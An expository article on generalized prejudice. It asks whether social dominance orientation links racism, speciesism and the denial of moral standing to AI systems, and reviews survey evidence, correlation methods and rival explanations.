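# Generalized prejudice: do racism, speciesism and the rejection of machine minds share a cause?

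## Prejudice, moral standing and the idea of a shared factor

Generalized prejudice is the tendency of people who devalue one group to devalue other, unrelated groups. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, mostly in attitudes toward other people. For example, someone hostile to immigrants is more likely than average to look down on women or gay people. Later researchers asked whether the tendency extends to attitudes toward animals, and some now ask the same about robots and AI systems. If a single disposition causes all these attitudes, efforts against racism or sexism might also affect how people treat animals and machines.

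Prejudice is a negative attitude towards someone because of the group they belong to. Macmillan's *The Nature of Prejudice*, a social psychology textbook, distinguishes it from ordinary dislike by whether the dislike is justified. A woman who dislikes her neighbour because he stole her bicycle is responding to something he did. If she dislikes him because of the country he comes from, she is prejudiced, and she would feel the same about a neighbour from that country who had stolen nothing.

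In 1946, Eugene Hartley gave the classic demonstration that such attitudes are correlated. The handbook chapter *Generalized Prejudice* (2016) recounts that he asked people how much social distance they wanted from 39 groups, mainly ethnic ones, and included three groups that did not exist, such as the "Pireneans". The ratings correlated across groups, including the invented ones. Nobody had ever met a Pirenean, so the coolness towards them must have come from the respondents themselves rather than from bad experiences with the group. Eight years later, the psychologist Gordon Allport called the generality of prejudice "one of the facts of which we are most certain".

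### Species, substrate and moral standing

Speciesism means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. The idea comes from philosophers, notably Richard Ryder and Peter Singer. A standard example is a household that pays for its dog's operation and eats a pig for dinner. Dhont, Hodson and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Human-Animal Relations*, write that ranking dogs and cats above pigs and cows is common in many Western countries. Their definition is broader than the philosophers' core idea because it includes the belief that humans are morally superior to animals. Psychologists dispute whether the questionnaires used to measure speciesism isolate it in the narrow sense.

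Substratism, the counterpart of speciesism for machines, means giving an AI less moral weight because it is made of non-biological material. For example, a filmgoer might accept that an android on screen suffers exactly as the human beside it does, but still think its suffering matters less because it is made of silicon. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) describes the psychological process as similar to speciesism.

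Both terms presuppose moral standing, the status of a being whose interests count for their own sake. Kicking a neighbour's dog wrongs the neighbour and, most people would say, the dog, whereas kicking the neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour. Philosophers call a being with this status a moral patient, and psychologists often speak of a moral circle that contains such beings. People can care how a machine is treated without placing it in that circle. A parent who stops a child from smashing a toy robot, for example, may be worried only about the child. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021), a review of 294 academic items on the subject, uses "moral consideration" as a deliberately broad label that does not have to imply that the machine matters in itself.

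Harris and Anthis most often encountered sentience or consciousness as the criterion for moral standing, though some scholars propose autonomy, rationality or dignity instead, and others hold that standing arises from people's relationships with an entity. Sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experience. Almost everyone believes that a cat feels pain when it steps on a hot stove, but hardly anyone thinks that a smoke alarm, which also responds to heat and smoke, finds them unpleasant. Consciousness, or subjective experience, is slightly broader, because a being could in principle experience the world without anything feeling good or bad to it.

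Mind perception is the extent to which an observer credits a being with thought and feeling. People can attribute much of one and little of the other. A chess player may accept that a program plans ten moves ahead without ever wondering whether it dislikes losing. Pauketat finds this split typical of studies of machines, where people tend to attribute problem-solving and memory but not emotion. People who see more mind in a being usually give it more moral concern. Even so, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that people routinely leave AI systems outside the moral circle while voicing some concern for their welfare.

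### From answers to a score

Psychologists cannot observe a disposition directly, so they ask people how far they agree with a set of statements and average the answers. Two scales of this kind dominate research on generalized prejudice.

The questionnaire that matters more for what follows measures social dominance orientation (SDO), a preference for some groups standing above others. Ho, Sidanius and colleagues (2015) introduced a revised version in *The Nature of Social Dominance Orientation*, and the same team's *SDO7 Scale* (2015) lists its 16 statements. Respondents rate each one from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). Eight statements favour hierarchy, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups", and eight oppose it, such as "Group equality should be our ideal". Researchers reverse the answers to the second eight by subtracting them from 8 before averaging,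 so a higher score always means a stronger preference for hierarchy. For example, answers of 3 to the statement on inferior groups and 6 to the one on equality become 3 and 2, which average 2.5. Using both kinds of statement guards against bias from people who tend to agree with any statement.

The SDO scale names no race, sex, animal or machine, so if its scores predict attitudes to pigs, the correlation cannot come from items that mention animals. A statement about inferior groups already comes close to prejudice, however, which makes a correlation with racism less surprising than one with speciesism. Ho and colleagues also removed the older items that could express a wish to see one's own group win, because the revised scale was meant to measure support for hierarchy regardless of which group is on top.

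Right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) is a tendency to favour obedience, convention and punishment of those who deviate. The psychologist Bob Altemeyer built the standard scale, which has 30 items. *Investigating Right Wing Authoritarianism With a Very Short Authoritarianism Scale* (Bizumic and Duckitt, 2018) shortened it to six, two for each component. One item reads "What our country needs most is discipline, with everyone following our leaders in unity", and another, "There is nothing wrong with premarital sexual intercourse", is reverse-scored. RWA is easy to confuse with SDO, but the two are distinct in principle. An authoritarian may dislike vegans for flouting custom without caring much who ranks above whom, and a person high in SDO may have no respect for tradition.

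### Reading a correlation

Most of the evidence on generalized prejudice consists of correlations. A correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Researchers calculate it by converting each score to its distance from the average in standard deviations (a measure of typical spread), multiplying each person's two converted scores, and averaging the products. The result is positive if people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, and negative if they tend to score low on it. It ranges from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relationship and +1 means one score exactly determines the other.

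Squaring r gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other can account for. Bizumic and Duckitt found a correlation of .40 between their short authoritarianism scale and SDO among 152 Anglo-Australian students. The two measures therefore shared 16% of their variance (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), and the other 84% has other sources. In an online sample of 522 British adults, the correlation was .29, or about 8% shared.

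A correlation of 0.4, which means that one measure accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in the other, is respectable by the standards of attitude research. If both sets of scores follow the usual bell curve, about 63 of every 100 people who are above average on one measure are also above average on the other, against 50 if the two were unrelated. The pattern is therefore visible across a large group but is a poor guide to any one person. Measurement error in the questionnaires also lowers correlations. When Bizumic and Duckitt corrected for the imprecision of their six-item scale, the Australian figure rose from 0.40 to 0.47.

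When many attitudes correlate, researchers can ask whether the pattern could be reproduced by a common factor, an unobserved trait inferred from how the measured attitudes vary together. The handbook chapter estimates that such a factor accounts for more than half of the individual differences in devaluing attitudes towards immigrants, women, gay people, and old, overweight or disabled people. This is a large share, but the factor is a statistical summary, and theorists disagree about what produces it.

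### Four links in one argument

The thought that racism, speciesism and the rejection of machine minds share a cause, and that this could be put to use, combines four claims:

1. People who endorse speciesism also tend to be more prejudiced against human groups.
2. SDO accounts for that connection.
3. SDO also predicts who denies moral standing to AI systems.
4. Reducing prejudice among people would widen concern for AI systems.

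Any one of these connections could be absent even if the others exist. The connection between speciesism and prejudice against people is the easiest to check, because a single survey can measure both. Dhont and colleagues cite several studies that find it for racism, sexism and homophobia.

Dhont and colleagues argue that general prejudice against people would be unrelated to speciesism if social dominance orientation (SDO) did not contribute to both. This can be tested, because if SDO were the only link between two attitudes, their correlation should equal the product of each one's correlation with SDO. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SDO correlates at .5 with racism and at .4 with speciesism. The theory then predicts a correlation of .20 between the two attitudes. An observed correlation of .35 would mean that something else also links them, perhaps authoritarianism, since eating meat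 is a custom and authoritarians defend customs. Even a correlation of exactly .20 would not establish the direction of cause, because a person might learn contempt for animals first and come to favor hierarchy afterwards, and the correlations would be the same.

Extending the factor to AI is the newest step. One reason to expect it is that SDO, as Ho and colleagues report, predicts how people respond to groups they have never met, including arbitrary groups made up by experimenters, though all of those groups consisted of humans. In 2021 Pauketat conjectured that substratism would probably help exclude artificial entities from moral concern, much as speciesism and SDO exclude others. But people who like hierarchy may not think of software as a group that can have a rank.

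The near-consensus against AI rights also leaves little variation for a shared trait to explain. In a June 2026 poll of 2,585 people, reported in The Lion's *Poll* (2026), 77% of registered voters wanted AI always to remain a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Support for eligibility was the same among Democrats and Republicans. SDO is correlated with conservative politics in the United States, so if it strongly drove refusal, one might expect a gap between the parties. But party is a crude proxy for SDO, and granting legal personhood goes much further than granting moral standing. A yes-or-no question can also hide differences of degree.

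The last claim, about reducing prejudice, differs from the others because predicting who will include AI systems in the moral circle does not show how to change people so that they do. Surveys that follow the same people over time give slightly better evidence of cause. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which SDO predicted attitudes and behaviour up to four years later, and count this in favour of a causal role. However, none of those studies lowered people's SDO and measured the effect. For concern about AI, the question is whether changing people's attitude towards one group also changes their attitude towards another, and only an experiment that changes the first attitude can show this directly. Such an experiment could succeed even if SDO played no part.

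### Refusing out of prejudice and refusing out of disbelief

A person may deny moral standing to an AI system because they think there is nobody there to wrong, a reason that has no parallel in ordinary racism. In the opinion column *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?*, McCarthy argues that one can no more be cruel to a computer program than to a toaster, because inanimate objects do not feel pain. Whether that is true of present or future AI systems is contested, but either way, someone with no prejudice could reach his conclusion if they shared his belief about what these systems are.

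In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. Asked how confident they would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration, the public gave a median of 67% and the researchers 65%. Someone who holds both of the public's median views will exclude today's AI systems because 5% is below the 67% threshold, even without any hostility to machines.

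Dreksler and colleagues also asked about AI systems that do have subjective experience. Both groups were largely divided on whether to protect the welfare of such systems for its own sake, and support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment and closer to that for protecting businesses. This looks more like substratism, because respondents were asked to assume that the systems had experience, which should have removed the factual objection. But respondents may not have accepted that assumption, and some may have been worried about safety, since 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without.

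Moral concern for an AI does not always depend on beliefs about what it feels. In research discussed in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), some people were reluctant to harm an AI because doing so seemed "just wrong" or a mark of bad character.

The two kinds of refusal can also overlap. In six experiments, *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) found that people treat perfectly human-like robots differently from humans and regard them as lacking consciousness and a soul because they are not biological. The title classes this as speciesism. But whether consciousness requires biology is an open scientific question, and someone who thinks it does might still give full moral weight to a robot that proved them wrong. People's interests can also shape their beliefs about minds. Dhont and colleagues cite research in which people attribute less capacity to suffer to animals they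 class as food, and people might deny that machines have minds for similar reasons. Researchers cannot tell these people apart by asking only whether AI systems deserve protection. If they also ask what respondents think an AI system can feel, they can at least compare people who hold the same belief.

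## Why attitudes to races, animals and machines might share a cause

Theories of generalized prejudice differ on what prejudiced people react to, and some apply to AI much better than others. If prejudice is an aversion to anything foreign, it should extend to machines, which are among the things least like humans. A desire to keep supposedly inferior groups in their place would give people no particular reason to feel strongly about software unless they saw it as such a group.

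### Two motives behind one pattern

Because prejudices correlate with one another, Allport and his contemporaries concluded that some stable characteristic makes certain people hostile to rejected groups in general. Theodor Adorno and colleagues had proposed one in 1950, the authoritarian personality, and measured it with a questionnaire called the F scale. Duckitt and Sibley (2007) review the later research in *Right Wing Authoritarianism, Social Dominance Orientation and The Dimensions of Generalized Prejudice*. Altemeyer found that flaws in the F scale had somewhat inflated its correlations with prejudice, partly because people who agree with almost any statement scored high on both, and he built the right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale to correct this. In the 1990s Felicia Pratto, Jim Sidanius and colleagues introduced a measure of social dominance orientation (SDO), which predicted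 prejudice much as RWA did. Yet each scale predicted prejudice independently of the other, which would be odd if both measured a single prejudiced personality.

Duckitt's dual-process model proposes different motives behind right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and social dominance orientation (SDO). People high in RWA tend to see the world as dangerous and chaotic, so they value order and security and dislike groups that seem to threaten them. People high in SDO tend to see the world as a competitive jungle, so they want their own group on top and look down on groups that rank below it or compete with it. Two residents might sign the same petition against a hostel for asylum seekers, one because he expects crime and the other because he resents newcomers he considers inferior getting housing that he thinks belongs to people like himself.

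Duckitt and Sibley argue that earlier studies missed the difference because they mostly asked about ethnic minorities. Such groups are often low in status and also seen by the majority as a threat to its customs, so both scales predicted hostility towards them. In 2006 Duckitt chose groups with only one of these features. Of the two scales, only RWA predicted dislike of drug dealers and rock stars, and the sense of threat explained the effect. Only SDO predicted negative attitudes to physically disabled people, people on unemployment benefit and housewives, and competitiveness explained that effect.

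Duckitt and Sibley then tested whether one dimension could underlie all such attitudes. They asked 212 psychology students in Auckland to rate how warmly they felt towards 24 groups, from 0 to 100. A model with one dimension fitted very poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.57, and researchers usually want about 0.95 or higher. The ratings instead fell into three clusters. Attitudes to "dangerous" groups were related only to RWA, and attitudes to "derogated" groups only to SDO. Attitudes to "dissident" groups were related strongly to RWA and weakly to SDO.

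This seems to contradict the estimate in *Generalized Prejudice* that a single factor accounts for more than half of the variation in devaluing attitudes. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of groups. The groups behind that estimate, such as immigrants and disabled people, have all historically ranked low. The Auckland list included terrorists, violent criminals and Satanists, and a person's opinion of terrorists does little to predict their opinion of obese people. A single factor may therefore underlie attitudes to low-ranking groups but not to every group that people dislike.

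The motive that most shapes attitudes to AI may also differ between countries. Duckitt and Sibley (2016), in *The Dual Process Motivational Model of Ideology and Prejudice*, argue that society-wide conditions such as threat, competition and inequality activate the two motives and direct them at particular groups. If they are right, RWA might matter more for attitudes to AI in a country where people mainly hear about it as a danger than in one where they mainly know it as a helpful assistant.

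### Extending the wish for dominance to animals

The social dominance human-animal relations model (SD-HARM) applies the SDO half of this account to other species. Dhont, Hodson and Leite, in *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice* (2016), start from the observation that people sort living things into "us" and "them" much as they sort nations and races. Animals are then an outgroup, perhaps the clearest case of a low-status one. People who like hierarchy defend the ranking of humans over animals as they defend rankings among humans, and they adopt speciesist and racist beliefs to justify these rankings. On this account, speciesism and racism go together because both grow out of SDO.

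The argument follows an earlier one about politics. In 1996 Sidanius, Pratto and Bobo found that the correlation between racism and political conservatism largely disappeared once they took SDO into account. In the SD-HARM surveys, in Belgium, Britain and the United States, the correlation between racism and speciesism also largely disappeared once SDO was taken into account.

Dhont and colleagues leave open whether people high in SDO enjoy human dominance over animals for its own sake or care only about rank among humans. In the second case, they would resist a higher status for animals because it would also raise the status of people they liken to animals. A study by Milfont and Sibley makes the second possibility plausible. SDO predicted support for a new mine when high-status groups stood to benefit, but not when low-status groups would benefit as well. A general wish to dominate nature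 should have predicted support in both cases. Dhont and colleagues suggest a similar test for animals, comparing how people react to raising animals' status when this does and does not affect human groups.

RWA has a smaller role in this model, mostly by leading people to defend custom. Dhont and colleagues expect it to matter most for practices tied to a particular culture, such as bullfighting in Spain or whaling in Norway. An authoritarian Spaniard might defend bullfighting and be appalled by eating dogs, whereas someone high in SDO should be fairly untroubled by both.

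Low-status people can organise and demand change, which alarms those who benefit from the hierarchy. Animals cannot, and Dhont and colleagues point out that people feel threatened instead by the humans who side with animals, so those high in SDO or RWA tend to see the spread of vegetarianism as a danger to national customs. Supporters of legal protection for AI might meet the same reaction, particularly from people high in RWA, even if nobody felt threatened by the machines themselves.

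### How contempt for animals can feed contempt for people

Contempt for animals might also contribute directly to prejudice against people. The interspecies model of prejudice, which Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson developed, describes how. Hodson and Dhont (2023), in *An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations*, set it out in three steps:

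1. A person believes in a sharp human-animal divide, meaning that humans are different from animals and inherently superior to them.
2. The divide makes dehumanization useful. Likening a group of people to animals lowers the group only because animals already rank low.
3. Dehumanizing the group then supports stereotypes, dislike and discrimination, and in the extreme case genocide, as when Nazis represented Jews as vermin.

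Calling a people rats would not help anyone persecute them in a society that revered rats. The divide between humans and other animals is closely related to human supremacy beliefs, the view that humans are superior to other animals and entitled to rule them.

The model covers only insults related to animality. Hodson and Dhont expect a narrower human-animal divide to weaken the belief that some group is uncivilised but to do little to the belief that it is forgetful. Critics have also objected that people who persecute others know that their victims are human. Hodson and Dhont agree, but reply that dehumanization is a matter of degree and that people often deliberately compare others to animals to justify hurting them.

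SD-HARM and the interspecies model differ on whether improving attitudes to animals would reduce racism. If SDO produces both racism and speciesism, persuading people to think better of animals without changing their SDO should not affect their racism. Under the interspecies model it should reduce racism, because comparing people to animals would demean them less. Experiments that stress the similarity of humans and animals provide relevant evidence. Both models could be partly right, and Hodson and Dhont propose adding dehumanization to SD-HARM.

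The interspecies model extends easily to machines. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes likening people to animals from "mechanistic" dehumanization, in which people regard others as robots or objects. A manager who thinks of warehouse staff as robots may find it easier to ignore their exhaustion, and according to the model, this works only because people give robots no moral weight. This would explain how a low opinion of machines might harm workers, but not why racists in particular would hold that opinion.

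### Group membership or low status

Much of this theorising describes prejudice in terms of ingroups and outgroups. Bergh, Akrami and colleagues (2016), in *Is group membership necessary for understanding generalized prejudice?*, asked whether those terms are right. The groups in studies of generalized prejudice are mostly low in power and status, so a person who rejects all of them might be rejecting outsiders or looking down on the weak. Bergh and colleagues' seven studies included experiments and two national samples, of 9,907 and 4,037 people.

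Three results support the view that generalized prejudice is directed at low-status groups, rather than at any group other than one's own. Women and overweight people who scored high on generalized prejudice devalued their own groups, which loyalty to one's own group can't explain. Personality traits predicted prejudice against low-status groups far better than prejudice against high-status ones. In settings without differences in power or status, personality did not predict who favoured their own group.

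Bergh later described a wider survey in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He and Mark Brandt asked Americans how warmly they felt about roughly 40 groups and found three clusters of prejudice. The first was against marginalized groups, such as Muslims, Black people and poor people. The second was against privileged and conservative groups, such as the upper class and Republicans, and the third was against groups with unconventional or progressive values, such as atheists. Empathic and open-minded people felt warmer than others towards marginalized groups but colder towards privileged and conservative ones.

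These findings do little to weaken SD-HARM, which relies on the low status of animals and could do without the idea of outgroups. They are a bigger problem for the older idea that prejudiced people reject whatever is outside their own group. Attitudes to animals cannot easily show which explanation is right, because animals are both outsiders and low in status. AI systems are clearly outsiders to the human species, but their status is much less clear, so the two explanations predict different attitudes to them.

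### The one-factor model

The idea of a shared cause has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a common factor F influences every attitude, and that F and the attitude scores are all in standard-deviation units. Then

attitude = loading × F + remainder

The loading is the correlation between the attitude and the factor. The remainder contains everything else, such as upbringing, personal experience and careless answers. The model assumes that the remainders of different attitudes are unrelated.

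The correlation between any two attitudes is therefore the product of their loadings. A correlation is the average product of two scores in standard units. Multiplying the two equations gives the product of the loadings times F squared, plus terms that each contain a remainder. Those terms average zero, and F squared averages one because F is also in standard units, so only the product of the loadings is left.

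Take invented loadings of 0.8 for racism, 0.7 for sexism, 0.5 for speciesism and 0.1 for substratism. Racism and sexism should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, racism and speciesism at 0.40, and speciesism and substratism at 0.05. The full set is:

| | Racism | Sexism | Speciesism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.56 | | |
| Speciesism | 0.40 | 0.35 | |
| Substratism | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The factor then accounts for 64% of the variation in racism (0.8 squared), 25% in speciesism and 1% in substratism. All four attitudes would share a cause, but that cause would be almost useless for predicting who denies moral standing to machines. A survey of 400 people could not distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero, since the margin of error would be about 0.10 either way.

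Survey data can also contradict the model, because its four loadings have to reproduce six correlations, and many sets of six correlations will not fit. Suppose a survey matched the table except that speciesism and substratism correlated at 0.30 instead of 0.05. No set of four loadings comes close to that pattern, so something other than the common factor must connect the two attitudes. Human supremacy beliefs are an obvious candidate, because a person might regard all humans as equals and everything else as there for humans to use. A survey of only three attitudes tests the model much less strictly, since three loadings can usually reproduce three correlations exactly.

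Even if a single factor fit attitudes to races, animals and machines well, the fit would not show what that factor is. It could be a preference for hierarchy, a lack of empathy, or simply a habit of giving the least warm answer on every scale.

### What it means for SDO to account for a link

SD-HARM goes further than the one-factor model because it names the factor, and SDO has its own questionnaire. Researchers can therefore check whether racism and speciesism remain related once SDO is out of the way. The usual tool is the partial correlation, which estimates how closely two measures would be related among people who all had the same score on a third. For two attitudes x and y and a third variable z, it is

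(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √[(1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²)]

The top line subtracts the correlation that z alone would produce from the observed correlation. The bottom line rescales the result, because removing z also removes some of the variation in x and y.

Suppose, again with invented values, that SDO correlates at 0.45 with speciesism and 0.55 with racism, and that speciesism and racism correlate at 0.30. SDO alone would produce a correlation of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 between them, which leaves 0.0525 of the 0.30. Dividing this by the formula's denominator, about 0.746, gives a partial correlation of about 0.07. Most of the original correlation has gone, so researchers would say SDO accounts for the link.

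Dhont, Hodson and colleagues (2014), in *Social Dominance Orientation Connects Prejudicial Human-Human and Human-Animal Relations*, examined social dominance orientation (SDO), racism and speciesism in 191 Canadian students, calculating the correlation between each pair while controlling for the third. Controlling for racism reduced the correlation between SDO and speciesism only from 0.45 to about 0.36, and controlling for speciesism reduced the correlation between SDO and racism from 0.55 to about 0.49. Only controlling for SDO left the other two measures close to unrelated.

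This is decent evidence that SDO is the better connector of the three, but it has limits. The variable with the strongest correlations will always look like the connector, whatever the causal order. A small sample can also hide a remaining link. With 100 people, a true partial correlation of 0.15 would fail to reach statistical significance about two times in three. Measurement error has the opposite effect, because a poor SDO questionnaire leaves a link that a better one would have removed.

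Even if SDO accounts for the link between speciesism and other prejudices, it also leaves most of the variation in speciesism unexplained. A correlation of 0.45 between SDO and speciesism means that SDO explains about 20% of that variation. In their 2016 paper, Dhont and colleagues found nearly the same share in their own data, about a fifth, and said that SDO alone is not enough to explain speciesism.

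### What hierarchy theory predicts for AI

If SD-HARM applies to machines, people high in SDO should show less moral concern for AI systems. Racism and speciesism should both correlate with substratism, and these correlations should shrink towards zero after controlling for SDO. In the one-factor model, the loading of substratism would be well above the 0.1 in the example.

All of this assumes that people see AI as a low-status group. In some ways it fits that description. AI systems take orders, belong to their owners, work without pay and have no say in whether anyone switches them off. A person who believes that some groups exist to serve others could see AI as a clear example. But low status requires a place in a hierarchy, and many people may not rank a chatbot at all, just as they don't rank a dishwasher. If so, SDO would not shape their attitudes to AI.

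Others may see AI as high or rising in status, since it already outperforms most people at many prestigious tasks and some of its users defer to it. In the dual-process model, competitors can also provoke people high in SDO, so these people might still be hostile to a powerful AI. Bergh and Brandt's American survey is consistent with this. Prejudice against Jews and Asians belonged with prejudice against poor and Black people, although stereotypes portray Jews and Asians as successful. Bergh's interpretations include the idea that some people derogate any group that challenges the most privileged. Unlike animals, AI can also look dangerous, and in that case RWA should predict hostility to it at least as well as SDO does.

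Another possibility is that people high in SDO welcome AI. A company owner who wants to stay ahead of his rivals and depend less on his workers has good reason to like a machine that helps with both. The mining study suggests that such support would depend on who gains. People high in SDO should favour AI when it strengthens groups already at the top, and become less enthusiastic if it seems likely to make groups more equal.

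Liking AI and granting it moral standing are separate attitudes, however. A racehorse owner may adore his horse and still sell it for meat when it stops winning. SDO could therefore predict more support for using AI and less support for protecting it, and a survey that measured only warmth towards AI might make hierarchy-minded people look more concerned for it than they are. It might also make some egalitarians look less concerned than they are. They may be cold towards AI because they associate it with rich technology companies, much as Bergh's empathic respondents were cold towards privileged groups, and this coldness need not show whether they would mind an AI suffering.

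Whether people high in SDO would also look down on machines depends on why they look down on animals. If they enjoy dominance in general, they should look down on machines too. If they want to keep animals' status low because raising it would also raise the status of the people they compare to animals, there is much less reason to expect the same attitude toward AI, since it is hard to see which low-status people would gain from better treatment of a language model. With this second explanation, SD-HARM could be correct about speciesism and still predict almost no connection between SDO and substratism.

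### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative to a shared cause is that people deny AI moral standing because they do not believe machines have feelings. If so, their answers to a question about machine feelings should predict whether they deny AI moral standing, and measures of racism should add little to the prediction.

Comparing people with the same belief does not fully separate the two explanations, because SDO might motivate people to hold that belief. SDO would then cause refusal through disbelief, and controlling for disbelief would make SDO look irrelevant even though it started the process. The partial correlation is the same whether disbelief is a rival cause or a step between SDO and refusal. Experiments can do better by telling some participants that a machine feels and others that it does not, provided that participants believe what they are told.

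Feelings specific to technology are another possible cause of attitudes to AI. People differ in how much they enjoy new devices, how far they trust the companies that make them and how much they fear for their jobs. If these feelings drive attitudes to AI, opinions of driverless cars and self-service checkouts should predict those attitudes better than opinions of immigrants or pigs do. In the one-factor equation, the remainder for substratism would be large, and the common factor would explain little of the variation in it. These feelings might not concern moral standing. For example, a taxi driver might want driverless cars off the road without ever having wondered whether the cars have interests.

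Finally, people may dislike what is unfamiliar. Hartley's respondents wanted to keep their distance from the Pireneans, a group that did not exist and whose status they could not have known. A general wariness of strange things would make people cool towards both foreigners and machines, which could produce a correlation between racism and substratism even if SDO played no part. This explanation would gain support if the correlation survived when researchers controlled for SDO, and if it weakened as AI became an ordinary part of life. If SDO is the cause, familiarity should make much less difference, since speciesism persists towards pigs and cows, which have been familiar for thousands of years.

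## Surveys linking speciesism to racism, sexism and social dominance

People who score high on speciesism also tend to score higher on prejudice against human groups. Psychologists have found this in Canada, Belgium, Britain, the United States and the Netherlands, mostly with correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. In the surveys that also measured social dominance orientation (SDO), controlling for it removed most of the link between speciesism and ethnic prejudice, but only about half of the link between speciesism and sexism. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one-time questionnaires, so it is much stronger evidence that these attitudes go together than of why they do.

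### How closely speciesism and prejudice go together

In a 2014 survey, Dhont and colleagues asked Canadian psychology students how favourably they felt towards immigrants, Black people, ethnic minorities, Aboriginal people and Muslims, and counted lower ratings as more prejudice. They measured speciesism with eight statements about the treatment of animals, such as "The use of animals in rodeos and circuses is cruel", which they reverse-scored. The two measures correlated at 0.34 among 191 students, after excluding 18 who belonged to at least two of the rated groups. With those 18 included, the correlation was 0.28.

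For their 2016 paper, Dhont and colleagues repeated the survey in three countries. The Belgian sample was 118 psychology students, 85% of them women. The British sample was 198 people, mostly students, some of whom had passed the questionnaire on to a parent. The American sample was 573 White adults from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The speciesism questionnaires had 12 or 13 statements on practices such as hunting, factory farming, animal testing and the fur trade. The correlation between speciesism and ethnic prejudice was 0.32 in Belgium, 0.19 in Britain and 0.21 in the United States. When these samples were pooled with the Canadian one, the average correlation was 0.24 across 1,080 people.

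Speciesism and ethnic prejudice therefore share about 6% of their variance, and about 58% of people who are above average on speciesism are also above average on ethnic prejudice.

Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, built a six-item speciesism scale with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". When 333 Americans completed it twice, four weeks apart, their two scores correlated at 0.88, so the scale measures more than a passing mood. Another 242 Americans completed it along with established questionnaires on racism, sexism and homophobia. Speciesism correlated at 0.41 with sexism, 0.32 with racism and 0.17 with homophobia.

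The link with homophobia is less secure than the other two. Caviola and colleagues ran nine tests, so they required a p-value below 0.006 (the p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as large as the one observed if the two attitudes were unrelated). They report the link as significant, but a correlation of 0.17 among 242 people gives a p-value of about 0.008, just above that threshold.

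Students and online workers are not typical of the public, so Jaeger (2024), in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, turned to existing surveys with much broader samples. The larger was the 2008 wave of the European Values Survey, with 56,759 usable respondents from 46 countries, including Iceland, Russia, Turkey and Azerbaijan. Its only relevant question about other species was whether people agreed that "Humans were meant to rule over nature". Jaeger treated this as a measure of human supremacy beliefs, although it does not mention animals. To measure prejudice, Jaeger used a question asking respondents which of 15 groups they would not like as neighbours.

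Respondents who did not want neighbours of another race had 28% higher odds of agreeing more strongly that humans were meant to rule. If half of the other respondents agreed, for example, about 56% of those who did not want such neighbours would. After Jaeger controlled for sex, age, education, income, religiosity and political orientation, the odds were still 22% higher. Jaeger also counted how many of ten marginalized groups each person rejected, among them immigrants, Muslims, Jews and gay people. People whose count was one standard deviation higher had 14% higher odds of stronger agreement, or 12% after the controls. This is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.07. The link is much weaker than in the student surveys, probably partly because a single statement and a tick-list are crude measures.

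Jaeger concludes that the association was largest for racial prejudice, and that this supports likening speciesism to racism. But the two coefficients use different units. The racial coefficient, 0.244, compares people who rejected neighbours of another race with people who did not, while the coefficient for marginalized groups, 0.133, describes a difference of one standard deviation. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer cannot exceed 0.5, so in matching units the racial coefficient is at most 0.122, slightly below the one for marginalized groups. The survey results therefore give no reason to think that speciesism is closer to racism than to contempt for marginalized people in general.

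When Jaeger counted only the rejection of groups that are not marginalized, such as heavy drinkers, Christians, large families and political extremists, the association with human supremacy beliefs was close to zero and not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that some people simply give the unfriendliest answer to every question. A smaller 2019 study by Jackson found something similar among university students. *The Moral Divide Between High- and Low-Status Animals* (Krings, Dhont and Salmen, 2021) reports that speciesism in Jackson's samples was associated with negative attitudes to low-status groups, such as disabled people, but not to high-status groups, such as bankers. Both results fit the argument of Bergh and colleagues that generalized prejudice is directed at low-status groups.

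Jaeger's other survey covered 1,566 members of a Dutch panel whose average age was 59. Five statements measured prejudice against immigrants and people of foreign descent, and eleven questions were about meat, several of them about meat from conventional chicken and pig farms.

| Measure | Correlation with prejudice | Significant after controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude to conventional meat | 0.22 | Yes |
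| Willingness to eat a meat substitute weekly | −0.22 | Yes |
| Discomfort about conventional meat | −0.17 | Yes |
| Shame about conventional meat | −0.17 | Yes |
| Buying meat with a high welfare rating | −0.17 | Yes |
| Describing oneself as a meat-eater | 0.16 | Yes |
| Thinking conventional meat animal-friendly | 0.16 | No |
| How often one eats meat | 0.12 | Yes |
| How much meat one eats | 0.11 | Yes |
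| Thinking conventional meat morally acceptable | 0.09 | No |
| Guilt about conventional meat | −0.08 | No |

All eleven correlations pointed in the expected direction, and eight remained significant after Jaeger controlled for demographic factors and political orientation. But Jaeger did not adjust for running eleven tests. With the kind of correction Caviola and colleagues used, the results for shame and for the quantity of meat would no longer be significant, leaving six.

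The surviving associations are also modest in practical terms. Jaeger writes that people one standard deviation higher in prejudice were almost 30% more likely to describe themselves as meat-eaters, but that figure is the increase in the odds. About 59% of the panel did so, and raising the odds by 29% would bring the share to about 65%.

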